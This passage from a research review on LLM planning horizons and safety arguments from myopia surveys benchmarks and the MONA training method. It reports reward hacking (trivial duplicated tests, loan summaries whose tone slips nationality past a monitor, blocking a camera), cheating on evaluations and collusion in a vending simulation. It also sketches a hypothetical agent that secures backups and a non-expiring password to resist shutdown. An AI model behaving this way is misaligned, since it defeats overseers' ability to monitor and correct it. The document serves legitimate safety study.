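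In their account, the chance of an error rises as the reasoning gets longer, because the model finds it harder to pick out the current state from a growing text. They write the error rate at step *d* as ε₀ + *cd*, which gives an upper bound on the chance of *m* correct steps in a row:

exp(−ε₀*m* − *cm*(*m* + 1)/2).

For GPT-4o, the researchers use ε₀ = 0.02 and *c* = 0.001. The error rate doubles from 2% to 4% over 20 steps, and the bound reaches one half at about 22 steps. With a constant error rate of 2%, it would take about 34 steps. A rising error rate fits the data better than a constant one, but the researchers estimated ε₀ and *c* from the same accuracy curve, so the fit doesn't independently confirm the cause.

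The experiments also don't include a condition without written reasoning. Longer puzzles need longer reasoning, so the fall in accuracy could come from either. A prompt that encouraged models to reason at greater length, the closest thing to a direct test, raised accuracy by about one percentage point. This is some evidence that asking for more text doesn't help much, but no evidence that it does harm. Telling models the length of the shortest solution added about six points, and fine-tuning one small model on solutions of the right length added about one.

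| Condition, on puzzles of more than 20 swaps | Accuracy across the twelve models |
|---|---|
| Ordinary written reasoning | 17–42% |
| Access to an exact search program | 76–94% |

The search program finds the solution for the model, so this gap shows the value of a good tool, not the model's own horizon. The puzzle needs little foresight. Swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order brings the row one step closer to the target, so a greedy policy that keeps track of the row will solve it in the fewest moves. Much like Sinha and colleagues, Guo and colleagues therefore measured how long models can track a changing state, and the limit they found, 19 to 31 steps, isn't a limit on planning.

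Sokoban requires foresight because pushes can be irreversible. *SokoBench* uses simple levels to separate planning from keeping track of the board, and reports that reasoning models consistently get worse once a solution takes more than 25 moves. Even with these levels, it is hard to tell whether a model made a slip while listing the moves or had a wrong plan from the start.

The same problem affects *LongCoT*, a set of 2,500 expert-written problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each has a short question and an answer that a program can check, but solving it takes many connected steps and tens to hundreds of thousands of reasoning tokens. Leading models can do each step separately. When the benchmark came out, GPT 5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro solved 6.1%. Newer models have since replaced both, so these scores don't measure current ability.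 A model that got 99% of steps right would solve about 10% of problems with 230 dependent steps, even if its planning were perfect.

### Planning at every step, sometimes or never

*Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) varies how often an agent reasons. Llama 3.3 70B wrote a plan before every action, every few actions or not at all, in two environments. In one, the agent explores a network of points and sees only its immediate surroundings. In the other, a simplified version of Minecraft called Crafter, it gathers materials, makes tools and tries to survive.

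Agents that planned at intervals did better in both environments than agents that never planned or that planned at every step, as ReAct does. In the network of points, the agent that planned at every step also retraced its steps the most. The researchers found a similar pattern with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in a text adventure game, although the best interval varied.

Suppose an agent plans to search the east side of a map, takes one step, and then writes an equally sensible plan to search the west. Each plan may extend ten steps ahead, but the agent carries out only the first step of each and ends up where it started. Its written plans are long while its behaviour is short-sighted. Paglieri and colleagues describe this cost of instability as

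*k* × *f* × (1 − *Q*),

where *f* is how often the agent plans, *Q* is the average quality of its plans and *k* is a constant. They use the formula to organise their argument and did not measure its terms. It does suggest why frequent replanning isn't always harmful: if the plans are good, the cost is close to zero. The planner FLARE replans after every action too, but it compares simulated outcomes each time. The agent that always plans also accumulates the most text, so some of its trouble may come from losing important details in a long history.

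Prompting alone didn't get models to plan only when necessary, so the researchers trained them to do it. They recorded 1,024 games of Crafter in which the 70-billion-parameter model wrote a plan every two to twelve steps. They then trained one version of an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate the games with the plans included, and another to imitate the same actions without the plans. The version trained with plans made more progress, and it also did better after reinforcement learning. But planning helped only once the model had learned to write useful plans. When the researchers skipped the imitation stage, reinforcement learning with planning gave worse results than reinforcement learning without it.

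The trained model scored slightly higher than the untrained 70-billion-parameter model, 0.387 against 0.379, and wrote 85% fewer tokens. According to another language model that judged its games, it completed 20% of its plans, up from 16% before reinforcement learning, and deliberately replaced 41% of them as circumstances changed. Its plans therefore usually didn't predict what it would do. When the researchers penalised the model more heavily for writing plans, it wrote fewer of them and did not do much worse. They think the planning had moved into the model's weights, but many of the plans may have had little effect to begin with.

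### Training a model to write down what happens next

The content of the reasoning may matter more than its length. In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) controlled everything their models learned about planning from the beginning of training. Their tasks resemble crafting in a computer game. To make an item, the agent needs all the ingredients of at least one recipe, and may have to make those ingredients first. The researchers invented the rules, so a model couldn't rely on facts from elsewhere.

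Models trained to write out how an action would change the state of the world coped better with longer tasks than models trained to predict the next action directly. Because the two groups were trained differently, the comparison doesn't show what would happen if one turned off a trained model's reasoning. But it does suggest that writing helps with long tasks when the text predicts what actions will do, since looking ahead depends on such predictions.

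Models that had practised only single steps had trouble combining them into long sequences, but adding a small number of long examples to the training data helped a lot. Examples with poor decisions severely hurt performance, because mistakes add up over a long task. These results suggest that a model needs to learn how to put steps in order, as well as how to do each one accurately.

Men and colleagues also compared two ways of improving a model after its initial training. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, rewards whole attempts. In on-policy distillation, a teacher model evaluates every token that the student writes during its own attempts. Distillation worked over a wider range of conditions, especially when tasks were long and the initial training data were poor. A single reward at the end of a long attempt also reinforces any bad steps in it, whereas a good teacher can correct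 each step. But when the teacher used procedures that the student had never seen, distillation could damage what the student already knew without fully teaching it the new procedures.

### The comparisons by what they measured

| Study | What varied | What the researchers measured | Effect of more written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmied and colleagues | No reasoning or brief reasoning, same models | Share of untested options tried | More exploration, but the models still settled early |
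| *Sparks of Rationality* | Models with and without thinking | Choices between sooner and later rewards | No orderly discounting in most models, including several with thinking |
| Sinha and colleagues | No reasoning or long reasoning | Steps carried out when the plan is given | Much longer execution |
| Shojaee and colleagues | Thinking and non-thinking versions of a model | Puzzles solved at increasing sizes | Little or negative on small puzzles, positive on medium ones, none on the largest |
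| Guo and colleagues | A prompt for longer reasoning | Accuracy in tracking a changing state | About one percentage point higher |
| Paglieri and colleagues | How often the agent writes a plan | Progress in exploration and survival games | Positive up to a point, then negative |
| Men and colleagues | Training with or without written state changes | Success on longer tasks | Better results on longer tasks |

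## Agents observed on long tasks

Most laboratory results on written reasoning come from small or open-weight models working on games, puzzles or short questions. The strongest commercial agents now handle tasks that take people hours or days, and many write long reasoning as they go. Their record shows that agents can keep working over thousands of steps, but it shows much less about how far ahead they look, because an agent that gets frequent feedback can finish a long task without looking far ahead.

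### How METR arrives at a number of hours

For most of its tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to make attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An agent then makes six independent attempts at each task, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, on the assumption that difficulty rises with the logarithm of the human time. One can write the curve as

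*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *p*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. The chance is one half when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. For example, an agent with a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 1 would complete 92% of one-hour tasks, 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

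The curve averages over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips caused all its failures, it would succeed about half the time on each task, and six attempts would all end the same way on only about 3% of tasks. So there seem to be particular tasks that GPT-5 can't do. It may lack a skill they need, or fail to foresee some consequence, and the time horizon doesn't distinguish between these.

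### The latest figures

In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the interval is so wide because the test had few tasks left that the model couldn't solve. Of 19 software tasks that would take people more than 8 hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably. None of the test's roughly 230 tasks takes longer than 30 hours, according to METR's note on modelling assumptions (2026), so the upper end of the interval comes from extending the fitted curve to more than twice the length of any task. By May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

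Cheating made the next estimates even harder to make. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave estimates of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if runs with cheating are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of them robust.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues updated the measurements with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The rate of growth is more certain than any single model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time always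 changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

### How feedback can stand in for foresight

Suppose an agent faces a debugging task like METR's typical one, with 12 faults to repair one after another. It thinks only about the current fault and has a 60% chance of repairing each one on the first try. It will almost certainly fail if it has to make all 12 repairs without running the program, but if it can run a test after every try, it can retry any repair that didn't work.

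| Tries allowed per fault | Chance of repairing one fault | Chance of repairing all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 84% | 12% |
| 3 | 94% | 45% |
| 5 | 99% | 88% |

The agent's planning horizon is the same in every row. Retrying works only if the test is reliable and a wrong repair does no lasting damage. If a mistake on one fault would destroy the only copy of some data, the agent gets one try at that fault, and its chance of completing the whole task can't exceed 60%, however often it can retry the others. Foresight matters most when an agent can't undo a choice or sees the results too late to correct them.

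Long projects also tend to be divisible into shorter ones. Cotra, who works at METR, points out that several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, but a team can often benefit from splitting up a month of software work. In the extreme case, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size. One agent would assign the pieces, others would carry them out, and written records would connect them. She doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Much of the foresight would go into that division, because someone has to anticipate which pieces will depend on each other before anyone has built them.

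Agents had written a web browser and a C compiler by early 2026, which Cotra gives as examples of very precisely specified work that would take a person weeks or months. A precise specification helps an agent by settling many decisions in advance and making it easy to check whether each piece is right.

### A simulated year in business

Vending-Bench, from the AI safety company Andon Labs, tests whether an agent can run a simulated vending machine business by ordering stock, setting prices and collecting the cash. The Decoder reports that in the original version, the agent began with $500, paid a $2 daily fee and went through about 2,000 interactions per run. Andon Labs concluded that the models of the time lacked long-term coherence.

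Vending-Bench 2 covers a year and scores an agent by its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. The research group Epoch AI explains that the benchmark adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the best models use their tools consistently to the end. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led an earlier leaderboard with $7,204, followed by GPT-5.4 with $6,144.

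This is good evidence of persistence, and much of that persistence comes from notes. The agent writes 60 to 100 million tokens over the year, but the software keeps only roughly the most recent 69,000 in view, so by the end the agent can see about a thousandth of what it has written. It has tools for notes and reminders, and it loses anything it doesn't record.

An agent can make a profit over a year without much planning. Suppose a vending machine sells five drinks a day and deliveries take four days. The agent can follow the rule "reorder when 20 are left" all year without simulating anything, because the number 20 already allows for the delay. If hot weather doubles sales, the machine will be empty for two days and miss 20 sales, and the agent can then raise the number to 40. An agent with more foresight would have raised it before the summer, but the difference in the final balance would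 be small. Foresight matters more when a supplier may be dishonest, because payments in the simulation are irreversible.

The most recent results come from a competitive version of the test, which Vending Times covered in August in *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 each ran a machine on the same street for a simulated year, and could email each other under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 ended with the highest average balance, $11,182, which isn't directly comparable with the earlier figures because here the models had competitors.

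GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. This could be short-sighted, if the model gave up the later benefits of an agreement for a few quick sales. Or the model may have planned several steps ahead, proposing the minimum so that its rivals would raise their prices and it could undercut them. The sales record would look the same in both cases. The model's written reasoning might help to tell them apart, if that reasoning influenced the decision.

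### Agents that reason instead of checking

If agents depend this heavily on feedback, they can do worse when they reason instead of seeking it. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) measured overthinking in 19 models that worked on real software bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. They define overthinking as relying on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. It took three forms. Some agents kept planning and hardly acted, some issued a series of dependent commands without waiting for the first result, and some gave up or declared success because of what they expected to happen.

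Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the log of each run from 0 to 10, without information on whether the repair had worked. Four experts also scored 20 of the logs, and their scores correlated strongly with Claude's. Across about 3,900 runs, reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2. Models with higher scores solved fewer problems. Each extra point was associated with a drop in the share of problems solved of about 8 percentage points among reasoning models and 16 among the others.

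That correlation is hard to interpret because small models both overthink more and fail more. It is better to compare a single model under different settings, which the researchers could do with OpenAI's o1.

| Setting for o1 | Average overthinking score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 2.77 | 21.0% |
| High reasoning effort | 2.43 | 29.1% |
| High reasoning effort, with built-in tool commands | 1.05 | 47.7% |

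More reasoning was associated with slightly less overthinking. The score therefore measures neglect of feedback, which can occur with or without a lot of writing. The kind of training may also matter. The reasoning model QwQ-32B and the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B scored almost the same, at 2.28 and 2.31. Models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning averaged 6.7 across three sizes, while ordinary Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes averaged 5.0, though the two groups scored about the same at the two smaller sizes.

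Cuadron and colleagues also ran o1 at low effort several times on each problem and kept the run with the lowest overthinking score. Choosing between two runs raised the success rate from 21.0% to 27.3%. Choosing among three raised it to 30.3%, slightly above the rate for a single high-effort run, and the three runs together still cost less. This result doesn't depend on differences between models, so it is better evidence that the score measures something harmful. But a run that goes badly for another reason may also produce a log that looks like overthinking.

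Some of these agents plan far ahead but trust their predictions too much. For example, an agent that writes ten dependent commands at once assumes that each one will work as predicted. Jiang and colleagues showed that a planner with an inaccurate model of the world can do better with a shorter planning horizon. A software agent can shorten its horizon with little effort by running the first command and reading the result before writing the next.

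All 19 models date from early 2025 or before, and no one appears to have repeated the measurement on the leading models of 2026. Those newer models complete tasks that take people a day or more, which they could hardly do if they neglected feedback as badly as the worst of the earlier ones did. They may still neglect it to a lesser degree. METR notes that agents tend to take fewer actions than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and look up less. This saves time when the agent's expectations are right, but it would count as overthinking if they were wrong and the agent never checked.

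### Exploration in games, first drafts in research

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can learn the rules of an unfamiliar interactive environment by acting in it. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, posted the same month, gives a score of 79% on the standard setup for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

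An agent can't do this well if it settles early on whatever seems to work, as the Gemma 2 models did with their coloured buttons. It has to try some actions just to learn what they do. Current agents evidently can explore, at least in environments where each action's result appears immediately.

Results on research tasks were less favourable in the same month. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research, however, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings.

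Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. This could explain why they rely on a first attempt, which looks greedy because a second might reveal a better approach. An agent that overrates its first draft has little reason to write another, however much it cares about the final result. In that case, more lookahead wouldn't fix the problem, because the agent is misjudging quality.

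METR's new tasks point to the same weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 came "borderline above the bar", while those of a year earlier fell clearly below it. The agent gets no feedback on whether its design is good until a researcher tries to use it, so agents that depend on feedback instead of foresight should struggle, and they do. Another explanation predicts the same result, though. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks with automatic checks, so the models have had less training on other tasks.

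The gap may be large in ordinary work too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark estimates with data from inside OpenAI and Google. It extrapolates an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own staff's tasks and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply company figures of about 12 and 9 minutes. A fairer comparison matches each company's models to their own benchmark scores, which reduces the ratios to 33 and 41. An 80% threshold is also hard to meet on real requests. If more than a fifth of them are impossible or too vague to satisfy, no agent can reach it at any task length.

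### Why the gains can't be credited to reasoning alone

An agent from late 2026 differs from one of early 2025 in size, training, tools and memory, as well as in how it reasons. Some of these differences have large effects on scores. GPT-6.2 Astra scored almost 30 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 with a different setup around the same model. In the tests of o1, built-in tool commands added 18.6 percentage points, more than twice the 8.1 added by higher reasoning effort. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the command format accounts for all of that gain, since it added only 5 points on another benchmark. Newer models may also have learned from training on long tasks to take precautions, such as saving a backup before a risky change, that protect against distant consequences even when the agent doesn't reason about them.

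To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers would have to keep the model, tools and notes the same and vary only the reasoning effort. The tasks would need an early choice that the agent can't reverse, such as which of two data formats to use for a whole project. The researchers could control how many steps pass before the bad option causes trouble. An agent that depends on feedback should choose badly about as often at every level of effort. If written reasoning helps the agent plan further ahead, more effort should let it avoid the bad option even when the trouble appears many steps later.

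## What the evidence means for safety arguments from myopia

An agent that overlooks delayed rewards does worse at many tasks, but it might also be safer. Deceiving people, gathering resources and resisting correction usually require an agent to give something up now for a later benefit. Some AI safety researchers have therefore proposed building myopic systems on purpose.

1. A system that gives no weight to later consequences has no reason to deceive people, gather resources or resist correction for the sake of later gain.
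2. Developers can build such systems and can check that they have done so.
3. Such systems are useful enough that people would choose them over far-sighted ones.
4. Building them therefore lowers the risk from AI.

Premise 3 often goes unstated, but the conclusion depends on it, since a safe system lowers the risk only if people use it in place of a dangerous one. The argument is about a myopic objective, whereas most research on written reasoning measures computation or behaviour.

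### Where the hope comes from

The main worry behind the argument is *deceptive alignment*, in which a system with goals of its own behaves well during training so that it can pursue those goals later. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes this as giving up reward now for reward later, which a system with a myopic objective has no obvious reason to do. The essay's example is a system that imitates a person one step at a time. It would never give the person a simple plan just because someone following one is easier to imitate on the next step.

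*Partial Agency* (Demski, 2019) explains how ordinary training could produce this indifference. Suppose a model can answer one question in a way that makes the next question easier. This manipulative answer increases its error on the first question by 0.1 and reduces its error on the second by 2, so its total error falls by 1.9. But supervised training adjusts each answer according to that answer's own error. It therefore weakens whatever produced the manipulative answer, and it strengthens the parts of the network that answered the easier second question, whether or not they helped make it easier. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, explicitly credits earlier actions with later rewards.

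Demski suspects that most training produces some indifference of this kind, because learning depends on repeated episodes with feedback on each, but adds that a system could give myopic answers throughout training and still have less myopic values.

### Can a myopic agent still have a reason to deceive?

*Open Problems with Myopia* describes ways Premise 1 can fail, even though it looks almost true by definition. In the essay's example, pressing a button gives a reward of 1 in this episode and −10 in the next. If the agents in all episodes reason in the same way and all press the button, each gains 1 from its own press and loses 10 from its predecessor's, for a total of −9. If they all refrain, each gets 0. An agent that cares only about its own episode might therefore refrain, because its own choice is good evidence of what its predecessor did. This reasoning, known as *superrationality*,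 makes a myopic agent act as if it cared about its successors.

Standard reinforcement learning works against this conclusion. By the time an agent chooses, its predecessor has already acted, so pressing always earns 1 more than refraining, and training reinforces pressing. The agent would have to reason its way to cooperation despite this. A model that writes long reasoning has more room to do so, but none of the experiments on written reasoning tested whether models do.

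A more practical problem is that some harmful actions benefit the agent immediately. An agent that wants its overseer's approval on the current step has a reason to manipulate the overseer on that step. The goal matters as well as the horizon, since for any sequence of actions there is some myopic goal that would produce it. For example, a goal could reward the agent at each step for doing whatever a far-sighted schemer would do. *Open Problems with Myopia* considers such goals unlikely in practice because they are more complicated than most goals developers train for. Premise 1 is therefore reasonable if read narrowly, as the claim that a myopic objective removes one important motive for deception but leaves others in place.

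### Shallow lookahead is the wrong kind of evidence

Neither the four-in-a-row experiments nor the results of Wang and colleagues support premise 2, because both concern the agents' computation rather than their objectives. In the four-in-a-row experiments, the models' moves depended little on the deeper lines they had written. Wang and colleagues found that agents reasoning step by step often fell into traps that lookahead would have avoided. An agent that wants to win but fails to look far enough ahead still has a far-sighted objective, even though it pursues that objective badly.

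Choices alone can't separate the two cases, as Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, show with a model of agents that are perfectly patient but predict future rewards with random error. A sensible agent doesn't take a noisy prediction at face value. It moves its estimate towards what it would have expected without the prediction. Suppose that prior expectation is zero and the variance of the error grows in proportion to the delay *t*. On average, the agent then values a reward of *r* at

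*r* / (1 + α*t*),

where α is the error variance that each step of delay adds, divided by the variance of rewards in general. If α is 1, a reward of 10 is worth less than an immediate reward of 1 once the delay exceeds nine steps. An observer would conclude that the agent discounts the future steeply, although it doesn't discount the future at all.

If the agent thinks more carefully and α falls to 0.2, it will wait up to 45 steps for the same reward. In an earlier version of the paper, Gabaix and Laibson concluded more generally that such agents discount less when they think longer about a choice. An agent's apparent impatience may therefore disappear when a developer raises the reasoning effort or trains a better model. The agent would then act on later consequences that it had cared about all along.

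Ordinary next-token training doesn't guarantee myopic computation either. Wu and colleagues' myopia gap shows that a model can learn to store information that is useful only for predicting later tokens. Errors on later tokens can train what the model stores earlier in the same passage. This doesn't contradict Demski's argument, because ordinary training still discourages the model from choosing words to make later tokens easier to predict.

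Reinforcement learning on long tasks is a bigger problem for premise 2. If an agent gets a single reward on Friday for a project started on Monday, training reinforces Monday's actions according to Friday's result, whether the agent planned the whole week, followed a good habit or relied on notes. If an action on Monday made Friday's evaluation easier to fool, training reinforces that action too. An agent trained this way might still care about nothing beyond the end of the project, which is myopic in a sense. But the longer the project, the more a scheme can achieve before it ends.

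### A distant aim in the notes

A model with very short lookahead can be part of a system that pursues a distant aim. Suppose a company runs an agent in daily sessions, and its model never plans more than about eight tokens ahead. Each session begins with a notes file that contains a next step and an aim that a user typed months ago, "still be running in a year".

| Day | Next step in the notes | What the agent does | Next step it writes |
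|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List what this agent runs on | Finds that it runs on one server | Make a backup |
| 2 | Make a backup | Requests a second server and copies its files there | Secure access to the backup |
| 3 | Secure access to the backup | Creates a password that doesn't expire | Check the backup every month |

An agent could spend hundreds of sessions over a year making itself harder to switch off without any forward pass simulating that year. Once the agent has written that it aims to keep running, "make a backup" is a likely continuation, because human writing contains plenty of advice on how to keep things running. The next session only has to turn those words into a command. A probe of the hidden states would find a few upcoming tokens and nothing about the next year.

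This works for the same reason that a greedy policy can be optimal if its local score already reflects the future, and here the aim in the notes provides that score. If the user had written "finish the weekly report, then stop", the same network with the same lookahead would behave differently. The planning horizon of one forward pass therefore does not limit how long the whole agent pursues an aim.

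A defender of myopia can reply that this aim is written down. A person can read it, delete it and see whether the agent's behaviour changes, which is far easier than finding a goal in a network's weights. An agent that depends on its notes for every long-term aim is easier to correct than one that doesn't. But this helps only if the notes state the aim plainly and the model has no similar aim of its own. If training had given the model a tendency to protect itself, it might write the aim down again after someone deleted it.

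### Moving the foresight to an overseer

A developer could try to get useful long-term behaviour from myopic training by having an overseer judge each action in advance. The agent would then maximise approval on the present step, and the overseer would do the thinking about consequences. Critics of myopic training point out that this may change less than it seems to. For any approval score *M*(*s*, *a*), one can construct an ordinary reward that leads a far-sighted agent to the same choices:

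*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *M*(*s*, *a*) − γ × (the largest *M*(*s*′, *a*′)),

where *s*′ is the next state and *a*′ is any action available there. Take the agent that chooses between A, worth 1 now, and B, worth 10 two steps later, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. An overseer who foresees everything would give A an approval of 1 and B an approval of 8.1.

| Step | Overseer's approval | Equivalent ordinary reward |
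|---|---|---|
| Choose B | 8.1 | 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0 |
| Wait | 9 | 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 |
| Collect | 10 | 10 |

The last column contains the original rewards. An agent that maximises approval one step at a time and one that maximises total reward will both choose B, and both may benefit from working out what B leads to. Myopic training therefore doesn't prevent far-sighted computation.

However, the equivalence holds only if the agent can't interfere with its own feedback. Suppose a third action, C, achieves nothing useful but lets the agent raise a later reward reading to 100. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits C with that 100. Under myopic training, C receives only the approval the overseer gave it beforehand, which will be low if the overseer sees no point in it.

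The overseer's foresight is also a weak point for premise 3. *Open Problems with Myopia* adapts an example from Richard Ngo, a critic of myopic training, in which an agent plans to write a novel containing propaganda in favour of AI. An overseer who reads the propaganda may be persuaded to approve, while one who doesn't read it can't judge the novel's effects. An overseer who rejects everything they can't judge limits the agent to actions with obvious benefits, and people may then prefer a less restricted agent.

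### How MONA works

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method and tested it. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action to maximise

immediate reward + expected later rewards.

MONA replaces the second term, so that each action maximises

immediate reward + the overseer's approval.

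The approval is an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. It may come from a person, a learned model or even a long research project, but it must not depend on what happens after the action. The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent combines steps to get a high reward for something its designers don't want, when no single step would have earned that reward.

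A step lasts until the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment. In the language model tests, one step could be a response of up to 4,096 tokens. MONA restricts which events can earn an action credit, but it doesn't restrict written reasoning. A model can therefore think at length about the distant future before it acts, and the training rewards that thinking if it leads to an action the overseer approves of.

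Farquhar and colleagues prove that the only things a MONA agent has an incentive to control are the present state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. An ordinary agent also has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under the theorem, a MONA agent still has a reason to mislead its overseer now, but no reason to prepare a deception that would benefit it only later.

### The three tests

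In the first experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Tests earned reward if they were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent responded to a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. The ordinary agent got more reward, but the MONA agent did better on high-quality tests that neither had seen. The result is less representative of normal use because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve it.

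In the second test, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then accepted or rejected the loan based only on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so the best possible average score without nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

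The ordinary agent scored higher than that and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, for example by describing identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality had little effect on its performance.

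This experiment weakens the reply that an agent's written aims are easy to find. The summary was the only link between the two steps, and the monitor read all of it, yet the information still reached the second step. A summary's tone can carry one fact about an applicant, which is much less than a plan, but an agent's notes have room for far more information.

The third test, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was meant to push one box into the hole, and the episode ended when the camera detected this. An agent that blocked the camera first could push in both boxes and score twice. With a one-step horizon and accurate approval, the agent behaved as intended. It became more likely to block the camera as the researchers lengthened the horizon. In a version with a neural network, MONA also removed the behaviour from an agent that always blocked the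 camera at the start of training, so the method does more than keep an agent from discovering the hack.

### What MONA costs, and what remains open

A MONA agent can't learn a strategy whose value its overseer doesn't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 in a 2016 game of Go, which experts at first took for a mistake. MONA would probably not have learned that move. The method finds the best policy if approval is ideal, and does at least as well as an expert if approval is based on that expert's policy. But its usefulness depends on how good the overseer's foresight is. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for present systems, where they consider monitoring and repair sufficient.

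In the loan test, the hacking returned when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened next. They let a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the result as approval, and the agent learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the copy. The overseer therefore has to judge in advance whether a plan looks good, which makes the method demanding.

MONA also can't stop a hack that fits into one step. In the programming experiment, an agent could write code that recognises each test case and returns the expected answer. The developer has to keep steps small enough to evaluate, which is harder when an agent writes a whole program in one response. Written reasoning may make this worse, since a model that can reason for thousands of tokens before acting can design a more elaborate single action.

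Shortening the horizon isn't always safer either. Farquhar and colleagues construct a simple case in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the second looks far enough ahead to choose a promising path but not far enough to see the loss at its end. Demski's later, openly speculative essay *Myopia Mythology* suggests that extremely myopic and extremely far-sighted systems are both benign and that the danger lies between them. Little evidence supports such a general claim, but the constructed case shows that risk needn't rise steadily with the horizon.

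*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) follows up on how to produce the approval. In the data released with the original work, an ordinary agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases and did the intended task in 7.7%. An agent trained using MONA with perfect approval hacked the reward in 0% of cases and did the intended task in 99.9%. Heath replaced the perfect approval with the difference between the predictions of two learned models, one that predicted intended behaviour and one that predicted hacking.

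The best version of this learned approval produced no hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. An agent that rarely completes the task has few chances to cheat at it, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. Heath attributes the poor performance to too little training. The run used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. It remains unclear whether a learned overseer can make a MONA agent competent without bringing the hacking back.

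MONA supports a limited version of premise 2. Developers can remove the reward for multi-step hacks, and in these tests the hacks didn't develop. But the language model tests had only two steps, while current agents take thousands. Removing a reward also doesn't remove aims a model already has from earlier training. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and cite Ngo's concern that a model may learn to optimise for something within its own context, much as the agent with notes does.

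Another approach is to target a particular dangerous behaviour without shortening the agent's planning horizon. Thornley explores agents that have no preference about when people shut them down. Such agents could in principle plan far ahead without resisting shutdown. But this indifference is fragile. Under some plausible conditions, any small improvement to the outcome with later shutdown makes the agent prefer that outcome, and the agent might then resist being shut down earlier.

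### A ban on capable long-term planners

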